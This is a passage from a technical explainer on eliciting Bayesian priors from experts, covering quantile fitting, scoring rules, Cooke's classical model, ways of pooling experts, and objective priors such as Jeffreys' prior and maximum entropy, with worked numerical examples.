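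Experts rarely think in standard deviations, so analysts more often fit the curve to probabilities or quantiles. Another of Penn's examples has an expert who gives a 25% chance that the response rate is below 0.20, a 60% chance that it is below 0.35, and an 80% chance that it is below 0.50. (The chips above represent the same opinion.) A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. The standard remedy, which the SHELF software also uses, is least squares. If F(x) is the probability that the fitted distribution gives to values below x, the analyst chooses α and β to minimise

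[F(0.20) − 0.25]² + [F(0.35) − 0.60]² + [F(0.50) − 0.80]²

The minimum is at about α = 2.04 and β = 4.12.

| Response rate below | Expert's probability | Fitted probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% | 26.3% | +1.3 points |
| 0.35 | 60% | 57.6% | −2.4 points |
| 0.50 | 80% | 81.8% | +1.8 points |

The expert puts 35% of the probability between 0.20 and 0.35, but the fitted curve has only 31% there. Asking two questions instead of three would have hidden this misfit without improving the prior. Mikkola and colleagues recommend asking for more answers than the fit needs, because each answer is imprecise and a compromise among several is likely to be closer to what the expert believes.

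To check whether the misfit matters, the analyst can use the fitted curve to calculate something the expert was not asked about, and show the expert the result. For example, the curve gives about a 3% chance that more than 70% of patients respond. If that seems far too high or too low to the expert, the analyst can ask for more judgements or try another family of distributions.

Both of Penn's examples concern a response rate around one third, but they describe very different opinions. The beta distribution fitted to the mean and standard deviation gives only about a 6% chance that the rate is below 0.20, whereas the expert in the second example gives 25%. The second fit has a standard deviation of 0.18, so an analyst who guessed 0.10 would make that expert appear much more certain than they are.

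### Asking about data instead of parameters

In *predictive elicitation*, the analyst asks about observable data and works back to the prior. Suppose an expert says that the next patient has a 35% chance of responding to a drug. This gives the mean of the prior but not its spread, because a very confident expert and a very unsure one could both say 35%. To find out how confident the expert is, the analyst can ask what chance they would give the next patient after seeing ten patients take the drug and all ten respond.

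If the prior is a beta distribution, each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. Let n = α + β. The mean is 0.35, so α = 0.35n, and after ten successes the new mean is (0.35n + 10) / (n + 10). If the expert answers 55%,

0.35n + 10 = 0.55(n + 10)

4.5 = 0.20n

n = 22.5

The expert's prior, with α = 7.9 and β = 14.6, carries as much weight as 22.5 observations. Its standard deviation is 0.098, almost the same as in Penn's first example, but this expert never had to think about a standard deviation.

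The estimated strength of the prior is sensitive to the expert's answer. An expert who moves only to 50% has a prior equivalent to 33 observations, while one who moves to 60% has a prior equivalent to 16. An expert who reacts too weakly to imaginary evidence will therefore seem to know more than they do. Asking about several hypothetical samples of different sizes would show whether the expert's answers are consistent with a single value of n.

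Models with continuous outcomes have a similar problem. Suppose a doctor predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 20 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Some of that uncertainty is about the drug's average effect, and the rest is variation between patients. Standard deviations of 6 for the average and 8 for the variation between patients would give a total of 10, because 36 + 64 = 100, but so would 8 for the average and 6 for the variation. To find out which split the doctor believes, the analyst asks what the doctor would predict for a second patient if the first one's pressure fell by 30. With normal distributions, the prediction should rise by 3.6 points if the standard deviation for the average is 6, and by 6.4 points if it is 8.

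Kadane, Dickey and colleagues developed this approach for linear regression in *Interactive elicitation of opinion for a normal linear model* (1980). Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables, and experts seldom have direct opinions about the coefficients in that sum. They can more easily predict the outcome for a described case, such as a patient of a given age and weight. Predictions for enough different cases determine a prior for the coefficients.

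Mikkola and colleagues report that the method can handle at least four predictor variables but can't scale to hundreds, because the number of questions grows too fast. Falconer and colleagues add that predictive methods take longer than direct questions and that the analyst has to adapt them to each task.

### Treating the answers as noisy data

A least-squares fit gives one prior and no indication of how well the analyst knows the expert's opinion. The alternative is to treat the opinion as an unknown quantity and the answers as data about it. If b is the expert's belief,

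p(b | answers) ∝ p(answers | b) × p(b)

Here p(b) describes what the analyst thought about the expert's belief before asking, and p(answers | b) describes how accurately the expert reports it.

Suppose an analyst asks for the expert's median twice, in different words, and gets 30% and 40%. Least squares gives an estimate of 35%. If the analyst had no idea of the median beforehand and thinks such answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the analyst would also estimate 35%, but with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. This measures the analyst's uncertainty about the expert's median. The expert's own uncertainty about the drug is separate and may be much larger.

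A model of the expert's answers also helps in choosing questions. Before each question, a program can predict the possible answers to each candidate, calculate how much information they would provide on average, and select the most informative candidate. Mikkola and colleagues recommend this because an expert's time is expensive. The weakness is that somebody has to specify how noisy the answers are, usually without any data on that expert.

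Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations*, apply the idea to the whole curve, so the analyst does not have to assume the expert's distribution belongs to a particular family. They use a Gaussian process, which here is a probability distribution over possible density curves. The analyst centres it on a simple curve, such as a normal distribution, and assumes that the true curve is smooth. An answer such as "25% below 0.20" fixes the area under the curve to the left of 0.20, and the total area has to be 1. The curve's heights and the areas under it have a joint normal distribution under a Gaussian process, so the analyst can update on these facts with standard formulas. The analyst also has to exclude curves that fall below zero, because a density can't be negative.

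The result is a best estimate of the expert's curve and a band of other curves that fit the same answers. The band is narrow where the answers tightly constrain the curve and wider elsewhere. If every curve in the band leads to the same Bayes act, the analyst can stop asking questions. Otherwise, the analyst knows where to ask next.

The tails still depend partly on the curve at the centre of the process. In the earlier example of a late delivery, a normal curve there would give very long delays almost no probability, whatever the expert thought about them. *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions* (Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, 2007) extended the method to priors with thicker tails and let the facilitator include the expert's judgement of where the curve peaks. Moala and O'Hagan extended the method to several quantities at once, but Mikkola and colleagues found that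 it had been demonstrated on only two quantities.

### Fitting by simulation

In the examples so far, a formula connects the prior to the expert's answers. Many models have no such formula, but a computer can still simulate data from them. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, present a Python package that uses simulation to fit a prior to the answers:

1. The analyst writes the model as a program that generates data from parameter values, and chooses a form for the prior with adjustable settings λ, such as means and standard deviations.
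2. The expert answers questions about parameters, outcomes, or anything else that the program can calculate.
3. The software starts from trial settings, draws parameter values from the resulting prior, simulates data, and calculates the quantities that the expert judged.
4. It measures the mismatch between each simulated quantity t(λ) and the expert's answer t̂, and adds the mismatches up with weights: Σ w × D(t(λ), t̂).
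5. It works out which small change in the settings would reduce this total fastest, makes the change, and returns to step 3.
6. The analyst repeats the whole process from several starting points and shows the resulting priors to the expert.

Bockting and Bürkner call the total in step 4 a loss, but it measures how badly the prior fits the answers and is unrelated to the losses in the decision problem.

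They tested the package on a regression with three groups and four parameters. In place of a real expert's answers, they used twelve made-up numbers: the quartiles of the outcome in each group, and the quartiles of the proportion of variation that group membership explains. In the first test, the parameters had independent priors from standard families, with seven settings to find. Five runs reproduced the twelve numbers and produced nearly the same priors, though one standard deviation caused some difficulty.

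In the second test, a neural network represented the joint prior, so the prior could take almost any shape. All five runs again matched the answers, but the spreads of their priors differed substantially. The twelve numbers that were enough to choose among simple priors were too few to choose among flexible ones. A perfect match with the answers is therefore weak evidence that the software has found the expert's prior. If the expert finds some of the resulting priors implausible, the analyst needs to ask more questions. If all of them seem plausible, Bockting and Bürkner suggest choosing one or averaging them.

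For large models, lack of information from the expert is a more basic obstacle than lack of computing power. The software can adjust thousands of network weights, but no expert can answer enough questions to determine them. The method also requires users to write their model in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and Step 5 needs outcomes that vary smoothly, so counts and yes-or-no outcomes require a continuous approximation.

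### Asking for examples and their plausibility

Quantiles are hard to describe when several quantities vary together, but an expert can still give examples, such as a typical patient or an unusual one. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, proposes asking for examples x₁, x₂, … and a plausibility z for each. If p(x | λ) is the height of the prior's density at x, the analyst chooses the settings λ that minimise

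Σ [p(xᵢ | λ) − zᵢ]²

Suppose the expert's belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre. If the expert gives x = 1 a plausibility of 0.24, the centre could be 0 or 2. If they also give x = 3 a plausibility of 0.24, the centre must be 2. We can't expect real experts to report densities on the correct scale, so Pitcan also shows how to estimate an unknown scale factor along with the prior.

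One objection to this method is that people judge plausibility poorly. Mikkola and colleagues consider ordinary probabilities difficult for experts, and density curves harder. Pitcan responds by calculating how much error the method can tolerate. If the expert's examples are random draws from their belief, the analyst could ignore the plausibilities and fit the prior to the examples alone. Errors in the reported plausibilities do not affect that simpler method, but the variance of the least-squares estimate, which uses them, grows with the square of the reporting error. In the two families that Pitcan studied, the plausibilities help as long as their typical relative error is below about 65%.

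In tests with simulated experts whose plausibilities had 20% errors, eight examples were enough to place the centre of a normal distribution within 0.25 of the truth in 96% of trials. A beta distribution with one unknown shape parameter needed about 40 examples to reach the same rate.

Data from real people were less encouraging. Pitcan found no data set in which people had reported densities and the right answers were known, so Pitcan instead used eleven in which people estimated how many deaths various causes produce each year. Participants' estimates for common and rare causes were closer together than the true numbers. Even after a correction for this, the remaining errors ranged from 79% to 197%, above the threshold in every data set. These were averages over groups, so individuals probably did worse. Pitcan reasonably argues that estimating deaths from 41 causes is harder than saying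 which of two values one finds more plausible, but nobody has yet measured the errors in that easier task.

Pitcan then simulated experts with errors of this size. The estimated centre of a normal distribution was still right on average, so more examples would improve it. The estimated shape of the beta distribution was biased, and more examples would not remove the bias. The method asks experts for examples because it is difficult to describe many quantities at once, but the largest simulation had only two unknowns, the centre and spread of a normal distribution.

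### Checking the prior against the data

Once data arrive, the analyst can check whether they are surprising under the prior. Penn's package, bayprior, automates this for clinical trials, partly because draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in 2026 asks companies to justify their priors and test how much they affect the results. The main check treats the prior and the estimate from the data as normal distributions. If the prior has mean μ₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the data give an estimate μ₁ with standard error s₁,

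z = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(s₀² + s₁²)

If the prior has mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.10, and 18 of 40 patients respond, the estimated response rate is 0.45 with a standard error of 0.079. The estimate is 0.10 above the prior mean, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.127, so z is 0.10 / 0.127 = 0.79. A result at least this far from the prior mean has a probability of 43%, so the software finds no conflict.

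The check detects only large conflicts. With the usual 5% threshold, this prior would pass if the trial had anywhere from 6 to 23 responses out of 40 (15% to 57.5%). A wider prior is even harder to contradict, so passing the check does not show that the expert was well informed. When the check finds a conflict, the analyst still has to work out whether the expert was wrong or something went wrong in the trial.

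Penn points out that the software's five measures of conflict are not independent pieces of evidence, because they all depend on the distance between the prior and the data relative to their spreads. One measure, the "surprise index", should be the distance divided by the prior's standard deviation. That gives an index of 1.0 in this example, but the paper prints 0.786, which is the value of z.

Penn demonstrated the full procedure on an invented cancer trial with two invented experts. Their combined prior passed the check, and a deliberately pessimistic prior centred on a response rate of 20% produced a mild conflict, as it should have. Penn has not yet measured how often the software raises false alarms. The joint version of the check handles only two outcomes at a time, and the elicitation tools fit a distribution to one quantity at a time.

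## How can one tell whether experts' probabilities are good, and how are several experts combined?

An elicited prior may misstate what the expert believes, or it may accurately state a belief that is a poor guide to the world. People can detect the second kind of error once they learn the true values. They can't check directly for the first kind, because nobody can observe a belief and compare it with the prior. The analyst can ask a question again in different words, or show the expert the fitted distribution, as the statisticians in the MYPAN trial did, but these checks only compare the expert's statements with each other. The analyst can still give the expert a reason to be honest by scoring each answer once the outcome is known.

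### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose an expert reports a probability q for some event. A simple reward would be q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. An expert who believes the probability is 0.7 then has an expected score of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Reporting 0.7 gives 0.58, but reporting 1 gives 0.70, so the expert does best by claiming to be certain.

The quadratic score, usually called the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the squared error: (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. For an expert who believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

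p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. An expert who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.5, and 0.30 from reporting 1. A *proper scoring rule* is one that gives the honest report the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened, so it is infinitely bad if that probability was zero.

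This derivation assumes that the expert wants the best expected score, but a risk-averse expert who is paid according to the score may not. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and the expert's utility is the square root of the payment. An expert who believes 0.7 then does best by reporting about 0.65, and one who believes 0.9 by reporting about 0.83, because reports closer to 0.5 make the payment depend less on the outcome. One remedy is to let the score set the expert's chance of winning a fixed prize, because expected utility rises in proportion to that chance. Neither arrangement helps much if the expert has a larger stake in the answer, such as a doctor who badly wants a trial to go ahead.

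### Honest reports and good ones

A score can reward honest probabilities without measuring well how good they are. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the example of an expert who assigns a 50% chance of heads to each of 100 coin tosses. The penalty is the same whether a toss lands heads or tails, so the expert's total is the same for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, even though 100 heads would show that the expert was wrong about the coin.

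Their other example has two weather forecasters, who each announce a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated: it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days, and so on. For the second, it rains on 1 day in each group below 50% and on 99 days in each group above. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, with an average penalty of 0.09 against 0.17. (Nane and Cooke's own figures are twice as large, because they count rain and no rain separately.)

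Nane and Cooke conclude that such scores are generally unsuitable for evaluating experts. But the second forecaster is more useful to someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic, because those forecasts separate wet days from dry days almost perfectly, even though the percentages are badly wrong. At any threshold for cancelling between 5% and 95%, following the second forecaster leads to fewer picnics in the rain and fewer needless cancellations.

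### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's *classical model* measures each expert's calibration over a set of answers and uses it to weight the experts. The analyst mixes the questions of interest with *seed questions*, typically ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The seed questions come from the experts' field. For each question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

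These percentiles mark off four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If pᵢ are these intended shares and sᵢ are the actual shares over n seed questions, the discrepancy is

D = 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a discrepancy at least this large by chance. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom approximates this probability. The approximation is rough for ten questions but still good enough to detect large differences.

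An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an *information score*. For each question, the analyst takes a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the true value. If rᵢ is the share of that range in each of the expert's intervals, the score is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

An expert's information score is zero if they spread probability evenly over the range, and it rises as their distribution becomes more concentrated. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their information and calibration scores, except that an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

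Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the range is always 0 to 100, every median is 50, the true values fall evenly above and below 50, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | 5th and 95th percentiles | True values outside | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 80 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 77% |
| B | 30 and 70 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 23% |
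| C | 40 and 60 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0% |

Expert C's information score is five times A's, but C's weight would be under 1% even without the cut-off. Calibration scores differ far more than information scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's.

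In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether these weights give experts an incentive to be honest about each question. According to Nane and Cooke, the score rewards honesty only in the average probabilities over the whole set, and only as the number of questions becomes large. An expert could give nine intervals that are far too wide and one that is far too narrow, and have about the right number of misses even though none of the ten reflects what the expert believes.

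### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. In the 49 studies that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) collected in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, about three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. It seems natural to give more weight to the rest. Such performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, but this comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights, and a method should do well on the questions used to tune it.

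Clemen therefore tested the weights on questions they had not seen. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights predicted better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Other researchers later used the same method and found a significant advantage in a collection of 28 studies but none in a collection of 40.

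Cooke's main objection is that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights are proportional to how well each expert predicted the tosses, the experts count equally and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails drops to 32%. Leaving out a head lowers the probability of heads in the same way, so the outcome of every omitted toss gets a probability of 32%, although it gets 50% when the weights are based on all ten tosses.

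In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half, set the weights on each half, and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0012, but the probability of doing better in 20 or more is about 0.005. Colson and Cooke used every possible split that left 80% of the questions for setting the weights and 20% for testing, and performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

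The test score in these comparisons was again calibration times information, and performance weights won because of their higher information scores. Their average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Colson and Cooke found that the information score for performance weights was about double, which corresponds roughly to 90% intervals half as wide. With ten seed questions, only two are left for the test, too few to measure calibration well. Colson and Cooke point out that this weakness affects both methods equally, but it also makes narrow intervals count for more in the test than they do when the model sets the weights. The 42 wins out of 49 are therefore weaker evidence for performance weights if one cares mostly about avoiding overconfidence.

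The other main criticism is that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that the critics had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Cooke and colleagues later tested the criticism by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could still account for the differences in about a fifth of panels.

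This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across a set of seed questions. It doesn't establish that they are also better on the questions of interest, which often concern things nobody will observe for decades. Performance weights also require good seed questions, which someone has to find, and few analysts know the method. Cooke devised the model and co-wrote the three most favourable comparisons above, although the data are public and others can repeat the tests.

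### Linear and logarithmic pools

The classical model's weighted average is a *linear pool*. A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the experts' densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one:

Linear: p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x)

Logarithmic: p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂

Suppose two experts each give a normal distribution for a drug's response rate, both with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One distribution is centred on 30% and the other on 50%, and the two get equal weight.

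| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 40% |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 points | 5 points |
| Probability of a rate between 35% and 45% | 16% | 68% |
| Probability of a rate below 30% | 25% | 2% |

The linear pool has two peaks, one for each expert. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 40%, a value both experts considered unlikely. Suppose a company will abandon the drug if the probability of a response rate below 30% exceeds 10%. It would stop if it used the linear pool and continue if it used the logarithmic pool.

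The logarithmic pool has the clear advantage of giving the same result whether the analyst pools before or after updating on data. For example, the two physicians gave a patient a 1% and a 5% chance of disease before a positive test. The logarithmic pool of their priors is 2.3%, which the test raises to 17.2%, and the logarithmic pool of their separate posteriors is also 17.2%. Linear pooling gives 21.8% if the analyst pools first and 20.2% if the physicians update first. But a single expert who gives an event zero probability makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the others think.

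Analysts who average the experts' percentiles can make a similar mistake without noticing. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged interval runs from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. For the two normal distributions above, averaging percentiles gives exactly the logarithmic pool. Colson and Cooke report that averaged percentiles failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

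Averaging experts' best guesses is worse than pooling their distributions, even when the decision-maker only wants a single number. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted linear pools were both close to 200. Over 570 such predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. Cooke and colleagues call the ratio of 1.65 a 65% reduction in error, but it is a 39% reduction. It may also overstate the advantage of performance weights, because the weights seem to have been set using the same questions. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*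 (2026), Cooke explains that a few experts are wrong by such large factors that adding more people to the average can make it worse.

### Why shared errors make a pool overconfident

Experts in one field have often read the same papers and trained in the same places, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If each expert's estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

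σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If ten experts' errors are independent, combining their estimates reduces the variance to a tenth of a single expert's. With a correlation of 0.39 between errors, the variance falls only to 45%, so the ten experts are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 2.6. An analyst who multiplied the ten correlated experts' normal distributions together as if their errors were independent would get a 90% interval that contained the truth only 56% of the time.

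The figure of 0.39 comes from *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), in which Cooke examined 40 panels of at least ten experts. For each question, he took the percentile of each expert's distribution at which the true value fell. The figure is the average correlation between experts in these percentiles, so it's only a rough guide to the correlation between their errors. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in these percentiles, and differences between experts for less than 2%. On some questions, nearly all the experts were too high, or nearly all were too low.

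Adding experts to a linear pool does not in itself make the pool narrower. Its variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement can make up for individual overconfidence. Shared errors reduce that disagreement and can leave the pool overconfident. Suppose ten experts each claim a standard deviation of 5 when their errors really have a standard deviation of 10. If they all make the same error, their means are equal and the pool's standard deviation is still 5.

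| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the linear pool | Actual standard deviation of the error in its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | About 5.8 | 9.5 |

The pool is wider than it needs to be when the experts' errors are independent, because their estimates differ widely, but it is much too narrow when the errors are highly correlated and the estimates are close together. A logarithmic pool of these experts has a standard deviation of 5 in both cases, because its width doesn't depend on how far apart their estimates are. Performance weights can't remove an error that all the experts share. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of language models trained on much the same text.

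Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In Cooke's 40 panels, experts whose intervals contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' intervals tended to be better calibrated if the panel was well calibrated, and worse calibrated if it was not.

### Agreeing on one distribution

SHELF, the Sheffield framework, combines experts' judgements through discussion instead of a formula. The experts first write down their judgements privately, so that nobody anchors on a colleague's number. A facilitator then shows everyone the distributions fitted to these judgements, and the experts explain the evidence behind their differences. Finally, they agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. No expert has to accept it as a personal opinion, which makes agreement easier to reach.

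If two experts are relying on the same small trial, a group discussion can bring this out and the trial can be counted once, whereas a pooling formula has no information about the overlap. Discussion can also reveal misunderstandings, as it did when some of the MYPAN doctors were found to have misread questions. Hanea and colleagues warn that discussion can also make people overconfident, push them towards extremes, or lead them to conform. Its result is hard to verify or repeat, since another group with the same evidence might agree on something else.

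The *Delphi* method is meant to avoid social pressure by keeping the experts anonymous and apart. They answer a questionnaire, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they revise their own over several rounds. Delphi originally aimed at consensus, though many modern versions don't. Hanea and colleagues report that accuracy often improves between rounds, but answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Accuracy seems to improve only when experts see one another's reasons as well as their numbers. The experts still can't question one another directly, so misunderstandings are harder to clear up.

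Hanea and colleagues use a compromise called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first answer alone, then see each other's answers and discuss them. Each expert then gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates with a formula. The experts don't have to agree, so a decision-maker can see how much disagreement remains. Hanea and colleagues consider no single procedure best, since each has strengths and weaknesses.

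Discussion might reveal that the two experts who expected response rates of 30% and 50% were thinking of different patients, one of patients whose earlier treatments had failed and the other of newly diagnosed patients. Once they realise this, they may agree about the patients in the trial, and their shared answer could be close to 30% or close to 50%, whereas both pools would have had a mean of 40%.

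## Can a prior be had without asking an expert?

Eliciting a prior from experts takes time and money, and even a well-run panel can be overconfident. An analyst can instead calculate the prior from a formal rule, estimate it from data on similar cases, or ask a language model. All three still require judgement, though it can be harder to notice.

### Equal probabilities on which scale?

The oldest formal rule is the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. If a prize is behind one of three doors, each door gets a probability of 1/3. The rule causes problems when the unknown quantity can take any value in a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. How likely is it that a cube's side is shorter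 than half a foot?

| Equal probabilities over | The same event on that scale | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Below 1/2 foot | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | Below 1/4 square foot | 1/4 |
| Volume | Below 1/8 cubic foot | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes. If a buyer can use only the small ones, and an order is worthwhile when more than 20% of the cubes are small, the buyer should order if the prior is flat over sides but not if it is flat over volumes. Knowing nothing about the factory gives the buyer no reason to prefer one prior to the other.

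The same difficulty occurs when the possibilities are finite, because somebody has to decide what counts as one possibility. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If the four arrangements of labelled particles are equally likely, the chance that both are in the same state is 1/2. If only the number of particles in each state matters, there are three arrangements, and if those are equally likely the chance is 2/3. Physicists had to learn from experiments that photons follow the second count and that electrons follow neither, because two electrons can't share a state.

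The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to fix the principle by requiring an agent to assign the same probabilities in any two problems where it has the same knowledge. Someone who has no idea of the cubes' size should give the same answer whether the sides are measured in feet or in metres. A density proportional to 1/side meets this requirement, and it gives the same answer for sides, areas and volumes. But its total between 0 and 1 foot is infinite, so somebody has to name a smallest possible cube. The probability that a side is below half a foot is then 3/4 if the smallest side is 1/16 foot, and 7/8 if it is 1/256 foot.

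### Jeffreys' prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that gives the same prior whatever scale the analyst works on. It uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how well the data can distinguish a value of the unknown quantity from nearby values:

I(θ) = E[−d²/dθ² log p(x | θ)]

Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ). Let θ be the success rate of a drug, and let x be 1 if a patient responds and 0 if not. Then

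log p(x | θ) = x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ)

Differentiating twice and reversing the sign gives x/θ² + (1 − x)/(1 − θ)². The average value of x is θ, so

I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

The prior is therefore proportional to θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2), which is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2.

Now suppose another analyst works with some other measure φ of the same quantity, such as the log-odds of success. By the chain rule,

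√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

This is also the formula for converting a probability density from θ to φ, so the two analysts end up with the same prior. Both give a 59% probability to success rates between 10% and 90%. With flat priors they would disagree, because a prior flat over success rates gives that range 80%, while one flat over log-odds from −10 to 10 gives it 22%.

A drawback of Jeffreys' prior is that it depends on how the experiment will be run. Suppose 3 of 12 patients respond. If the plan was to treat 12 patients, Jeffreys' prior gives an estimate of 26.9%. If the plan was to continue until three patients had responded, the Fisher information is different, the prior becomes proportional to θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2), and the estimate is 24.0%, even though the data are the same. Someone who thinks a prior should express what was known before the experiment will find this hard to accept.

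Jeffreys' rule does much worse with many unknowns. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives the example of a table with 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys' prior in effect adds half an observation to every category. The two categories that contain all the data then get a combined probability of (2.5 + 1.5) / 503, or 0.8%, and the 998 empty ones get the other 99.2%. Berger and his co-authors know of no problem with several unknowns in which they would recommend the rule.

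Flat priors can fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent measures 1,000 quantities once each, with an error variance of 1, and all the true values happen to be 0. With a flat prior for each quantity, every individual posterior is sensible. But the agent will conclude that the average of the squared true values is about 2, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1, when it is 0. Very wide normal priors give almost the same result, and Berger and colleagues consider them more dangerous than flat ones. In some problems a flat prior leads to a posterior whose total probability is infinite, and the analyst will usually notice because the computation fails. A wide normal prior always gives an answer there, but the answer depends on the arbitrary width.

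### Reference priors and maximum entropy

*Reference priors*, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, are the usual alternative to Jeffreys' rule. The idea is to choose the prior that the data are expected to change most. The expected change is how far the posterior moves from the prior, averaged over the possible data sets, as the experiment is repeated without limit. Berger, Bernardo and Sun made this idea rigorous for the general case in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (2009). In ordinary problems with a single unknown, the reference prior is Jeffreys' prior.

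With several unknowns, the reference prior depends on which of them the analyst wants to know about. In the table of 1,000 categories, the reference prior for the first category's probability differs from the one for the second's. Berger and colleagues argue that this dependence is necessary for the posteriors to have good properties, such as 95% intervals that contain the truth about 95% of the time. But the dependence is awkward for an agent that has to make several decisions, because the agent would need a different set of beliefs for each question. Berger and colleagues look for a single prior that is a good compromise. For the table, they recommend adding about 1/1,000 of an observation to each category. The two categories with data then get about 50% and 25% of the probability, and the empty ones share the remaining 25%.

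*Maximum entropy*, which Jaynes championed, is for an agent that knows something about a quantity but not enough to determine a distribution. Among all the distributions that fit what it knows, the agent chooses the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a delivery can be 0, 1 or 2 days late, and the agent knows only that the average delay is half a day. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% would fit, with an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and so would 75%, 0% and 25%, with an entropy of 0.56. The highest possible entropy is 0.90, which comes from probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. By choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy, the agent avoids ruling out a delay that it has no evidence against. Another argument for this rule is that it protects against the worst case.

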